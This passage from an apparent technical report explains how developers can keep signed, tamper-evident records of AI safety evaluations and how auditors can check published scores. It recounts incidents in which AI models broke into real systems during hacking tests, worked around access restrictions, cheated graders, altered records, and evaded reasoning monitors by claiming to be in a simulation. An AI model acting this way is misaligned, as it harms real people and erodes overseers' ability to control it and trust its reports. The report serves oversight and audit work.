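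The developers built the plugin for training, model registration and predictions. The tag belongs to a registered model, so evaluation runs that don't register one may not get linked. A team that wants to use the plugin for safety evaluations should number the attempts itself and test whether the links work before relying on them.

### Sigstore and in-toto

A team can also assemble a system from parts that software developers already use. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a tool for signing AI models. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). To verify the model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the signed list.

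*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying format, which can cover weights, configuration files and datasets in one signature. NVIDIA uses it for all the models it hosts in its NGC catalog. A team can use the signed list to fill in the checkpoint field of an evaluation record. The format's section for custom fields was still planned when Maruseac and colleagues wrote, so the rest of the record needs to be stored elsewhere.

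That home could be an in-toto statement. in-toto is a framework for signed claims about software, and in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a claim with a few fields. The subject is the thing that the claim describes. The predicate holds the details, and the predicate type names their format. A statement about attempt 5 would look roughly like this:

```
subject:         sha256 a94f... (the checkpoint)
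predicate type:  safety evaluation attempt, version 1
predicate:       the full record of attempt 5
```

in-toto identifies a subject only by its hash, so an auditor can find every statement about a94f even if the checkpoint's name has changed. A general type for test results already exists, according to Xygeni, but a team would probably want its own type with fields for the plan, the attempt number and the token budget. It can put the finished statement in a DSSE envelope.

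Sigstore can also sign without a long-lived key. The signing program proves its identity through a login provider and receives a certificate valid only long enough to sign once. The certificate and signature then go into the public version of Rekor, the log that Atlas adapted. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says this helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. For evaluations, the identity should belong to the job launcher, not the researcher.

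This only works if somebody watches the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool, rekor-monitor, that alerts people when somebody signs with their identity. An auditor could set it to watch the launcher's identity and get an alert for each attempt the launcher signs. The auditor would then have counted seven attempts before the developer published anything.

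The public could also count the entries in a public log and see how often a company tests its models, which some companies would dislike. Sigstore lets companies run a private log instead. A private log is only as trustworthy as the company that runs it, so the company would still have to anchor the log's root hash with an outside party.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper version of the log that accepts DSSE envelopes. Sigstore planned to have witnesses check the log. The log doesn't store the signed statements themselves, so a team has to keep them, along with the proof of inclusion that Rekor returns with each upload and a signed timestamp from a separate service. Sigstore replaces the log from time to time and eventually shuts the old one down. A company that keeps its records for ten years should therefore assume that the log won't be available when an auditor asks about it.

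Some evaluation tools have begun to use these parts. Akka's *Signed evidence* describes a product for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Each run produces an in-toto statement in a DSSE envelope, with the outcome of every attack. The open-source tool in insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* has separate commands to create, sign and verify a statement. A person or script has to run them after the evaluation is complete, so a crashed attempt would leave nothing to sign. Both tools produce good evidence about a particular run, but they would need a shared log to show how many runs there were.

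### Write-once storage and the securities rule

Write-once storage prevents changes instead of making them detectable. The storage system blocks anyone from altering or deleting a file until a set date. If the launcher writes each record and transcript there as soon as an attempt ends, neither the researcher nor the tracker's administrator can alter or delete them before then. This also preserves the files themselves, which a hash can't do.

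An administrator who can shorten the retention period or close the whole account can still get rid of files in write-once storage. The storage also doesn't check whether the records it receives are accurate, so if somebody changes 44 to 34 before the upload, it will preserve the 34.

US securities firms have long experience with keeping records that cannot be quietly rewritten. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, preserve their records. It used to require write-once storage for any records kept electronically. In October 2022, the SEC changed the rule to allow an audit trail as an alternative, and firms had to comply from May 3, 2023.

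SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains what the audit trail must contain:

- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action
- the identity of the person who took it, where there is one
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

The last requirement makes this trail much stronger than the Weights & Biases audit log, which doesn't keep old values. The SEC made the change so that many firms could use their ordinary business systems instead of keeping a separate write-once copy.

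The rule relies on legal duties and doesn't require hashes, signatures or anchoring. A senior executive or an outside company must promise in writing to give regulators the records, and regulators can demand the audit trail along with them. Most AI developers have no comparable regulator that can inspect their evaluation records at any time, so an audit trail they control would be weaker evidence.

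WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out that the rule's audit trail covers only final records that a firm has to keep, not drafts or earlier versions. For example, a broker must keep a trail for its daily list of trades, but not for each update to the list during the day. If lawmakers copied the rule for AI, a developer could argue that attempt 7 was the final record and attempt 5 a draft. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to define every attempt as a separate record.

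### Whom each protection stops

The table compares how four protections work against the people who might want to change the record of attempt 5. The comparison applies only if the record was true when it entered the system.

| Protection | A researcher who can edit runs | An administrator of the tracker or its database | Managers who control every system in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker's audit log | Often exposes them, if the team has one and reads it | Misses direct database edits, and they may be able to delete the log | No protection |
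| Write-once storage | Stops them from changing the stored copy | Stops them, unless they also run the storage | Works only if the settings or an outside provider prevent early deletion |
| A signed, chained log | Exposes them | Exposes them, unless they also hold the signing key | No protection, because they can rebuild and re-sign the log |
| A log anchored with an outsider | Exposes them | Exposes them | Exposes changes to anything already anchored |

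For gating evaluations, a company should combine an anchored log with write-once storage. The log lets an outsider detect a missing or altered record, and the storage makes it likely that the records and transcripts will still exist when somebody asks for them. For everyday experiments, the tracker's own audit log is usually enough.

### Correcting a record

An append-only log needs a way to correct honest mistakes. Suppose that on November 16, an engineer finds that the grader counted one task in attempt 5 as solved when the model had failed it, so the score should be 43, not 44. The team leaves the original entry unchanged and signs a separate note, as it would for an invalid attempt. This note becomes the ninth entry and contains the original entry's hash and the corrected score.

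Anyone holding an earlier root can confirm that the log has only grown. An auditor can see both scores and judge whether the reason for the correction is convincing. The correction makes little difference here because 43% is still above the threshold, but a correction from 44% to 39% would deserve a much closer look.

The team should leave the original run in MLflow unchanged too. If somebody edits its score, a check like the ar-io plugin's will report a mismatch, and the auditor will have to work out whether the edit was a correction or a cover-up. It is better to log the correction as a new run that refers to the old one.

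The proof of inclusion for attempt 5 remains valid after the ninth entry corrects its score, so an outsider who receives only that record and its proof won't learn of the correction. Developers should hand over a record with any later entries that refer to it.

### Erasing personal or hazardous data

A team sometimes has to delete data permanently. A transcript might contain medical details that a privacy law may require the company to delete, or working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network. Deleting the file may be impossible on write-once storage, and deleting an entry from the log would break every link after it.

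The usual solution is to encrypt the data before storing it and destroy the key when the data must be erased. The recording system encrypts each transcript with a separate key, hashes the encrypted file and puts that hash in the record. To erase transcript 62, the team destroys its key, which doesn't affect the other 99 transcripts. The encrypted file still matches its hash, so the log remains intact, but nobody can read the contents.

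The keys must not be kept on write-once storage or in old backups, or somebody could recover them. The team also has to find any unencrypted copies. For example, the inspect-mlflow package uploads the full Inspect log, including the same conversations, to MLflow.

Hashing offers little privacy for short pieces of personal data such as a researcher's name, because anyone with a staff list can hash each name and look for a match. The record should contain a random ID instead, and the company can keep the list that connects IDs to names somewhere that allows deletion. This matters even more on a network like Arweave, where nobody can remove an entry later.

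Someone could also destroy a key to get rid of evidence, so the team should log each erasure with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. For gating evaluations, the company could require the auditor's agreement before erasing a key, perhaps by giving the auditor a backup copy of each one. If an erasure is urgent because a transcript is dangerous, the auditor could read it on the company's premises before both copies of the key are destroyed.

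### When recording fails

Signing services and public logs sometimes go down, so a team has to decide in advance what happens to an evaluation when they do. A fail-open system, like Inspect's hooks, lets the run continue without a record, while a fail-closed system stops it.

The ar-io plugin lets users register a model even if anchoring fails. But as *Model and Decision Proofs* explains, it refuses to load a registered model if the files no longer match the hash on record. This makes sense for a company serving customers, because a swapped model could do much more harm than a delayed proof.

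In a safety evaluation, failing open would let a researcher avoid leaving a record just by disconnecting the signing service. A strict system would prevent this by stopping everything when signing fails, but it would also stop during ordinary outages. Sigstore aims to keep its public log available 99.5% of the time, which allows for about 44 hours of downtime a year. If the log went down in the sixth hour of attempt 5, a strict system would throw away most of a day's work and add another interrupted attempt to the history. After a few such losses, engineers would look for ways to bypass the system.

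A company can avoid most of the disruption from signing-service outages by requiring the service only at the start and end of a run. The launcher doesn't start a gating evaluation until the service has accepted an opening record. If the service fails during the run, the evaluation continues, and the system saves its records on separate storage and sends them when the service returns. Nobody may use the score to approve a release until the system has signed and anchored the run's record, so an outage can delay a decision but doesn't destroy any work.

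Records anchored late need some scrutiny, because someone could have edited them before they were anchored. Each entry should include the time the evaluation ended, and the outside log or timestamp service provides the time of anchoring. An auditor who finds a ten-hour gap between the two can check whether the service was down. If only the attempts with bad scores have long gaps, the outages probably weren't accidents.

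## Checking a published safety result against the record

Suppose an auditor can read the signed history and has the developer's safety report, which gives the model's score as 36% and the danger threshold as 40%. The auditor also needs two things from outside that history: the developer's real public key, and a hash of the log that a third party received at the time. Neither should come from the developer on the day of the audit.

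### Finding the entry behind the figure

Ideally, the report gives the hash of the record behind each figure, so the auditor can look it up. Otherwise, the auditor has to search the history for the checkpoint or the plan and find a record that matches the published figure. In the invented example, that is attempt 7, with 36 of 100 tasks solved.

If no record contains the published score, somebody may have made it up, but they may also have rounded a number, averaged several attempts or left some tasks out of the total. The team may also have signed a correction, so the auditor should look for later entries that refer to attempt 7. An honest developer can show the calculation, and the auditor should get the published score by repeating it.

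The auditor then checks the record's signature and asks for a proof that the record is in the log whose hash the third party holds. The signature check may fail only because an exported copy is formatted differently or because the company has changed its key since November. If the original envelope fails with the key the company used that day, somebody has probably altered the record. A proof of inclusion can fail because the developer computed it for a newer version of the log. If the developer can't produce a valid proof for the right version, the record wasn't in the log when the third party received the hash.

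The plan needs the same checks, and the third party must have received the plan's hash before attempt 1 began on November 9. An open-source tool called falsify automates part of this. It hashes a file containing the metric, threshold, dataset hash and seed, and can get a timestamp for the hash from an outside service. If somebody later lowers the threshold in the file from 0.85 to 0.80, the tool prints "TAMPERED" and exits with an error. According to its documentation, a timestamp shows only that the file existed by that time, not that the run came afterwards or the reported result is true. The tool's MLflow plugin puts the hash in an editable tag, so an auditor should rely on the timestamp instead.

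### Matching the tested model to the released one

If a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can download the files, hash them and compare the result with the record. If the model is available only through a commercial service, somebody has to hash the files on the machines that serve customers, preferably while the auditor watches.

Customers can't do that, but they can run the same test on the public service if they have the tasks. This catches only large differences. With 100 tasks, chance alone can plausibly explain a gap of up to about 13 points between two runs of the same model.

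A mismatch between the hashes often has an innocent cause. The company may have compressed the weights, converted them to another file format, or trained the model further after the test. Further training is common because developers start testing before a model is finished. According to Anthropic, one of the hacking evaluations in which Claude broke into real systems used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. But further training can leave customers with a model that nobody tested. The auditor should ask what changed and whether the team repeated the evaluation afterwards.

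A case from 2025 shows how much an evaluation record can matter, though it involved capability benchmarks, where companies want high scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better internal setup or a different set of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said the released o3 was a different model. An evaluation record would have had a field for each of these differences.

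The same month, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model as ranking second on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gives the better answer. Meta had entered an experimental version optimized for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

A product can behave differently from the tested model even when their weights match, because the product may have a different system prompt or extra safeguards. Developers usually switch off their cyber safeguards for hacking tests, as Anthropic did, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure what the model could do without them. But if a test measures how often a product refuses harmful requests, the auditor has to check that the test used the same safeguards as the product.

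### Recomputing the score from the transcripts

The auditor hashes the 100 transcripts, compares the hashes with the signed list, and runs the recorded version of the grader on the transcripts. In the example, the grader is a program that looks for hidden text, so it should count exactly 36 successes.

If the total differs from the published one, somebody may have run a newer grader by mistake. An AI grader's decisions can also vary between runs, and people may have overruled some of them. The record should contain enough detail to tell these causes apart. It is more worrying if the auditor can reproduce the published score only with a grader that the team adopted after reading the transcripts.

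Reproducing a published score doesn't show that the result is right, because the grader can be wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its tests of companies' models. In a hacking task graded by a program that looks for hidden text, a model might find the text in a file that somebody left unprotected, and the program would count this as a successful break-in. The program would also fail a model that ran out of tokens just before printing the text. Anthropic has published case studies of AI agents altering records and mislabeling a transcript, so an auditor who uses an AI grader should check some of its decisions by hand.

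The number of transcripts to read depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Attempt 7 needed only four more successes to reach 40%. Suppose the grader wrongly failed four of the 64 tasks it counted as failures, and the auditor reads some of those 64 transcripts at random:

| Transcripts read | Chance of including at least one of the four errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 33 | 95% |

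The EU code requires at least five samples from each relevant evaluation, but with a result this close to the threshold, the auditor might as well read all 64.

Transcripts can also reveal errors in the record's other fields. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. If the team had copied that statement into a signed record, the signature would have been valid even though the record was false. To check for this error, the auditor can search the transcripts for public web addresses that responded.

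### Listing every attempt

Next, the auditor asks for every entry under the same plan and receives entries for seven attempts. The attempts should be numbered without gaps, and each opening record should have a matching end record. If a number is missing, someone may have removed an entry, or the launcher may have assigned the number to a job that never started. The job scheduler's logs should show which happened, and the auditor needs them anyway to look for attempts that never entered the history.

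The auditor should also search for the checkpoint's hash, because a team could sign two plans for the same test, one with a threshold of 40% and the other with 45%, and later mention only the one that suited it.

A single run can be very misleading. In UK AISI's hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone who read one of the 43 runs at random would have had about a four-in-five chance of finding no such action.

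Companies sometimes make many attempts and publish only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let companies keep such variants' scores private, so readers of the ranking could not have known how many Meta had tried.

### Asking why attempts were dropped

In the example, the team published one score out of seven attempts, so the auditor needs a reason for each of the other six. Attempt 3 is easy to check, because the list of tools in its record has no network scanner.

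The auditor can ask for the machines' error logs from the crashes in attempts 1 and 6. Attempt 6 finished 57 tasks before it crashed, so the auditor can also compare its results with those for the same tasks in the completed attempts. This is fairer than comparing overall percentages, because the easier tasks may come first. If the model was doing much better than usual when the attempt crashed, the auditor should examine the cause more closely.

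Attempts 2, 4 and 5 finished, and nobody signed a note declaring any of them invalid. The developer might still have a good explanation, such as a token budget that turned out to be too small, but a change of budget would appear in the records. If the auditor finds the same checkpoint, tools, dataset, budget and grader in all four completed attempts, the developer has four measurements of the same thing and no recorded reason to prefer the last one.

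An explanation written now is weaker evidence than one signed before anyone had seen the score. The auditor can ask R. Lind, who authorized attempt 5, why the team ran the test again the next day, and compare the answer with messages from that week.

### What the four scores show

The four completed attempts scored 31%, 38%, 44% and 36%, with a mean of 37.25%. To find out whether chance could explain the differences, the auditor can calculate the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the model's true success rate:

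```
sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n ) = sqrt( 0.3725 × 0.6275 / 100 ) = 0.048
```

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. The result is 4.8 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the four scores is 5.4 points. Chance alone would make four attempts vary at least this much about 29% of the time. The scores are therefore no evidence that something went wrong in attempt 5 (44%) or that somebody manipulated attempt 7 (36%).

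This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, but a real test has easy and hard ones. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 45, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 35. Only those 35 can cause differences between attempts, so the standard error falls to about 3 points. Scores this far apart would then occur only about 2% of the time, so the auditor should look for a change that the records missed. The results for each task would show which case is closer to the truth.

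The scores also leave some doubt about whether the model is above or below the threshold. By the simpler calculation, a model with a true success rate of exactly 40% would still average 37.25% or less over four attempts about one time in seven. The developer can decide in advance how to handle this doubt, but can't remove it by choosing a score.

The table shows how different rules in the plan would have changed the auditor's verdict.

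| Rule fixed in the plan | Result | Verdict on the published 36% |
|---|---|---|
| The last of exactly seven attempts counts | 36% | Correct |
| The mean of the completed attempts counts | 37.25% | Wrong figure, but the model is still below the threshold |
| The highest completed score counts | 44% | Wrong figure, and the developer should have held back the release |
| No rule | None | The developer has no basis for choosing 36% over the other scores |

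The plan in the example has no such rule, so the developer can't defend 36% as the result of the evaluation. It can publish all four scores and explain its decision. A reader who thinks the mean is the natural choice would probably accept that the model fell below the threshold, but the developer would be asking for that judgment after seeing the scores.

A rule to count the last attempt works only if the plan also fixes the number of attempts. Otherwise, the team can keep making attempts until it gets a score it likes. A model with a true success rate of 44% has about an 18% chance of scoring below 40% on one attempt. If the team makes four attempts and publishes the lowest score, the chance rises to about 55%.

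The maximum has the opposite problem. A model with a true rate of 37.25% would reach 40% at least once in four attempts about 79% of the time, so a team that tests more often is more likely to have to hold back a safe model. There is still a good argument for using the maximum in a hacking test, because a real attacker can try again after failing. A team that accepts this argument should fix the number of attempts and set the threshold for that number.

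A more cautious plan could require the mean to be at least two standard errors below the threshold. The standard error of a mean of four attempts is about 2.4 points, so the mean plus two standard errors would be about 42%. Under that rule, the developer would have to hold back the release or run more attempts.

### What published reports leave out

Auditors will often find that a report contains too little to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons, lists selective testing and disclosure among the known problems. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared companies' reports with that standard and found that they varied considerably. Some reports omitted details that would have been easy to add, such as the number of questions in a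 benchmark. Sometimes there is no report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites an April 2025 TechCrunch article by Maxwell Zeff about OpenAI releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

Few published evaluations state in advance what would count as a bad result. The developer of falsify examined 29 case studies from a Singapore government program that asks participants to publish their thresholds. A reader could work out the rule separating good results from bad in only three of them. The developer sells services that address this problem, but it has published its assessment of each document so that others can challenge it. It also used falsify in its own test of a method for watermarking AI-generated text. It fixed 12 pass marks in October 2026, before the main run, and then reported that the method had met eight of them.

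A report can also mislead by leaving out a fact rather than a score. In July 2026, Anthropic published a 14,000-word post about a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an assistant at a fictional version of the company, overruled a senior person. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), the post did not mention that this person was a fictional version of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. His name appeared only in the transcripts. An auditor who only recomputed the scores would have missed this, so it is worth reading the full transcripts behind a report's main examples.

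### Searching old transcripts

An auditor may also want to search old transcripts for a problem that nobody was looking for when the evaluations ran. Anthropic did this several times in 2026, and its first search missed a serious case.

On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had accessed real systems during hacking evaluations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

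Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic described the impact of the cases it had identified "to date" as minimal, but could not promise that its review of millions of transcripts had found every case.

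These searches were possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. The fourth incident went unnoticed for months because the July search left out the transcripts that contained it. A signed history would help an auditor find such a gap, because they could compare the hashes of the files searched with the hashes of all the transcripts on record. But an auditor who searched only the evaluations recorded as having internet access would have left out the same transcripts, because the developer believed those evaluations had no access.

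The scope of a search also affects what a company can conclude from finding nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, reported no cases of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources without permission. That finding is useful, but an outside partner had built the evaluations behind all four incidents.

AI reviewers can also miss incidents. In testing, Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, failed to flag the Claude Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Auditors should therefore search for what the model did, such as connecting to a public address, as well as what it wrote about its actions.

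Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief. Nobody could have made this correction if the company had kept only its July summary.

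### When the transcripts are confidential

Developers have good reasons not to publish some transcripts. The transcripts may contain working attacks, and publishing the test questions lets other developers train on them, which makes later scores less meaningful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing overall results and giving authorized reviewers controlled access to the details. Reed and colleagues similarly suggest sharing withheld details with an independent third party. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a generous example because it lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it.

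An auditor who has the signed records but only the hashes of the transcripts can still check quite a lot:

- how many attempts the history contains, when they ran and whether any numbers are missing
- whether the team signed the plan first, and whether the signed score meets the threshold
- whether the system prompt, dataset or checkpoint changed between attempts
- whether the same transcript appears in two attempts, which would suggest that somebody copied it

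The last check doesn't work if the team encrypts each transcript with a separate key, because two encrypted copies of the same file have different hashes.

The auditor can't tell from the hashes alone whether the score is right, because the 100 hashes could belong to files of random text. To check, the auditor can choose some entries at random after the developer has anchored the list, and read those transcripts on the developer's premises. The developer can also run the recorded grader on all 100 files while the auditor watches and sees only a pass or fail for each task.

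Those 100 passes and fails contain no attack instructions, so the developer could give them to the auditor even if the transcripts must stay secret. The auditor could then add up the score and check whether the differences between attempts are consistent with chance. The record of attempt 5 has only the totals, so a team that expects a confidential audit should add the hash of a task-by-task list before it signs.

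## What it costs to build and run

A single processor core can sign a million evaluation records in about half a minute. Most of the cost of a signed history comes from the engineers who build and maintain it, and from storing transcripts for years.

### What a developer has to build

Much of the software already exists. Sigstore's tool for signing models is free, and its format works with a company's existing keys or a private copy of Sigstore, according to OpenSSF. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, notes that a signed claim can cover a model's test score as well as its weights. But Google (2025), which helped develop the tool, described signed datasets and tamper-proof metadata records as future goals. A developer who wants signed evaluation records therefore has to write several parts of the software.

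| Part | Existing open-source software | What the developer has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint hashes | Sigstore's model-signing tool | A launcher step that runs the tool and stores the result |
| Record format | in-toto statements, DSSE envelopes and JCS | The list of fields for a safety evaluation |
| Capture | Inspect's hooks | A signing hook, and opening and closing records in the launcher |
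| Signing and logging | Sigstore and Rekor | Login rules for the launcher, key backups and a queue for outages |
| Checking | Tools that verify one signature or proof | A tool that lists every attempt under a plan and flags gaps |

The developer also has to decide what to do with old runs. Hashing them is quick, but somebody would have to work out which plan each one belonged to and which attempt it was. Kao warns that older systems may need a translation layer to turn their logs into structured records, and that an auditor then has to trust that layer too. It takes less work to export the old runs as they are, sign one hash of the whole export and label it "imported".

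Published figures for staff time are scarce, so this estimate uses assumptions. Suppose two engineers spend six months building the system, and maintaining it takes half of one engineer's time, including on-call support and help for auditors. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the company pays $300,000 to build the system and $150,000 a year to run it. A company might pay much less if it already sends every evaluation through one launcher, and could pay several times as much if it has ten teams using different frameworks.

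### How long hashing takes

A frontier model's checkpoint might fill 1 TB. At an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing it would take about eight minutes, but measured speeds vary widely. Sigstore timed its tool on a 14 GB model, using one machine with 48 virtual processors and another with two. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) tested an 8.6 GB model on a workstation. The public benchmark *openssl_dp-st* measured hashing speed on a 16-core server without reading files from a disk. The last column of the table assumes that hashing time grows in proportion to size.

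| Test | Measured result | Time for 1 TB at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Server benchmark, 16 cores, no disk reads | 25.9 GB per second | 39 seconds |
| Sigstore, 48 processors, in parallel | 14 GB in 2.1 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Sigstore, 48 processors, not in parallel | 14 GB in 12.2 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Gan and Ghodsi, slowest processor method | 8.6 GB in 26 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Sigstore, 2 processors | 14 GB in about 2 minutes | 2.4 hours |

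Sigstore's times include signing and come from a single run of an older version. The parallel test split the model into 1 GB pieces. Schrock (2025) later made this the tool's default size in *change default shard size to 1GB*, after tests in which it was 5% to 87% faster than pieces of about 1 MB. The larger pieces also make the list of hashes much shorter, since a 1 TB checkpoint has about a thousand 1 GB pieces but about a million 1 MB pieces.

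Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to a graphics processor (GPU), which made it up to 269 times faster with a hash method called SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up, the same GPU made hashing 1.1 to 30 times faster. They compared the GPU with a processor that hashed the data sequentially, so a team that already hashes in parallel would gain less. Signing the finished hash took only 9 milliseconds.

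These results may not carry over to frontier models. Sigstore's larger machine had 200 GB of memory, so it may not have needed to read the 14 GB model from disk during the test. A 1 TB checkpoint wouldn't fit in that memory, so disk or network speed could limit how fast it's hashed. On Sigstore's smaller machine, which had 4 GB of memory, parallel hashing was no faster, perhaps because the processors were waiting for the disk. But frontier developers usually spread a checkpoint across many machines, and each machine can hash its own part.

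Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that one processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. A rate of 2 GB per second is therefore reasonable for planning, though a company should still time its own checkpoints. Newer versions of the signing tool can trace each operation, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

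### Recording how a model was trained

Detailed training records can take far more computing time and storage than evaluation records. *ProvQML* (2026) describes a system that traces a model's parameters back to individual pieces of training data. In its largest test, the calculation took 273 seconds, compared with 54 seconds in a similar system that recorded no history. The recorded data also grows with the size of the dataset and the number of training steps, so this method would almost certainly be impractical for a frontier model.

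An evaluation record only needs a summary of each run, which requires far fewer resources. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore used the yProv4ML library to record training runs of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They shrank one file of records from 39.8 MB to 2.7 MB by storing the measurements in a more compact format. In *yProv4ML* (2025), the same researchers report using the library on more than 500 GPUs. Neither paper gives a figure for how much the library slows training. Atlas, the Intel Labs system described earlier, slowed training by less than 8%, but on much smaller models.

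### An estimate for a million runs a year

Suppose a company makes a million evaluation runs a year and keeps everything for ten years. The estimate also assumes:

- Each run produces a 500-byte envelope and 50 MB of transcripts.
- The runs test 1,000 different checkpoints a year, each 1 TB in size, and the launcher hashes each one once.
- A machine as fast as Sigstore's larger one costs $2 an hour.
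- Storage costs the same as Amazon's list prices for its US East region in September 2026. Standard storage cost $0.023 per GB per month, and Deep Archive, which is meant for files that people rarely open, cost $0.00099.

The envelopes take up 500 MB a year and the transcripts 50 TB. The table shows the costs in the tenth year, when the company has the most data to store.

| Item | Amount | Cost in the tenth year |
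|---|---|---|
| Signing a million records | 28 seconds on one core | Under $1 |
| Storing ten years of envelopes | 5 GB | About $1 |
| Hashing 1,000 checkpoints | 42 hours | $83 |
| Hashing the year's transcripts | 2 hours | $4 |
| Storing ten years of transcripts in Deep Archive | 500 TB | $5,940 |
| Or storing them in standard storage | 500 TB | $138,000 |
| Staff | Half an engineer | $150,000 |

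Kao measured the signing time, 28.4 microseconds per record, in a test on invented events. Kao expects a million signed records to take up a few gigabytes rather than 500 MB, but that would still cost very little to store.

Over ten years, staff would cost $1.8 million, including the work to build the system. Storing the transcripts would cost about $690,000 in standard storage or $30,000 in Deep Archive. The total therefore depends mostly on the staffing assumption, which is also the least certain number in the estimate.

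Longer transcripts could change that. The 50 million tokens that attempt 5 could produce would take roughly 200 MB. If every run were that long, ten years of standard storage would cost about $2.8 million, more than the staff would cost. Compression would help. Padovani and colleagues compressed their 39.8 MB text file to 8.7 MB. The team should compress transcripts before encrypting them, because encrypted data barely shrinks.

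A sensible compromise is to keep the latest year's transcripts in standard storage and move older ones to Deep Archive, which would cost about $19,000 in the tenth year. The team should first bundle each run's transcripts into one file, because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bills an extra 40 KB for every archived file, according to its *Amazon S3* pricing page. With 100 separate transcripts per run, that would add about $2,600 to the Deep Archive bill in the tenth year.

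Hashing also becomes expensive if the launcher hashes the checkpoint before every run. A million hashes a year would take about 42,000 machine-hours and cost $83,000. The security reason for doing it is that somebody could swap a model after its only check. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking a model every time it is used, and mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. Hashing the checkpoint once and keeping it in write-once storage should be enough for most runs, but the launcher should hash it again for gating evaluations.

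Even then, someone could replace the file between the check and the moment the model loads. Spoczynski and Melara want to close this gap by hashing the model on the GPUs that run it. *gpu-hashlib*, an early open-source library, is meant to make GPU hashing available for model signing. GPU tools may combine the hashes of a model's pieces in their own way, so the record should include the method used.

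### What an audit adds

At the speed Kao measured on a 16-core machine, an auditor could check the signatures on all ten million records from ten years in about a minute. Rehashing all 500 TB of transcripts would take about 21 hours at Sigstore's parallel speed.

Getting the transcripts out of an archive costs more. At Amazon's cheapest retrieval rate, restoring all 500 TB would cost $1,250, plus $11,500 for each month that the restored copies stay in standard storage. Sending them to an auditor over the internet could cost another $45,000 at the $0.09 per GB that AWS uses in one example. AWS doesn't charge for transfers to another customer's account in the same region, so the auditor could avoid this charge by opening an account there.

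Reading the transcripts could cost more than anything else in the estimate. If a token takes up four bytes, one year's transcripts contain 12.5 trillion tokens. Having an AI model read them all would cost $1.25 million, assuming a price of $0.10 per million tokens. If a simple scan first narrowed them down to about 2%, as in Anthropic's search for internet access, the cost would fall to about $24,000.

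### Delays and outages

Signing adds almost no time to an evaluation that lasts hours. Anchoring takes longer, because the program has to contact an outside service. The ar-io plugin's documentation, *ar-io-mlflow*, states that anchoring a run typically takes a few seconds, during which the script waits. A three-second wait would hardly matter in a long run like attempt 5, but it would make a 30-second test 10% longer. This is another reason to anchor everyday runs in batches.

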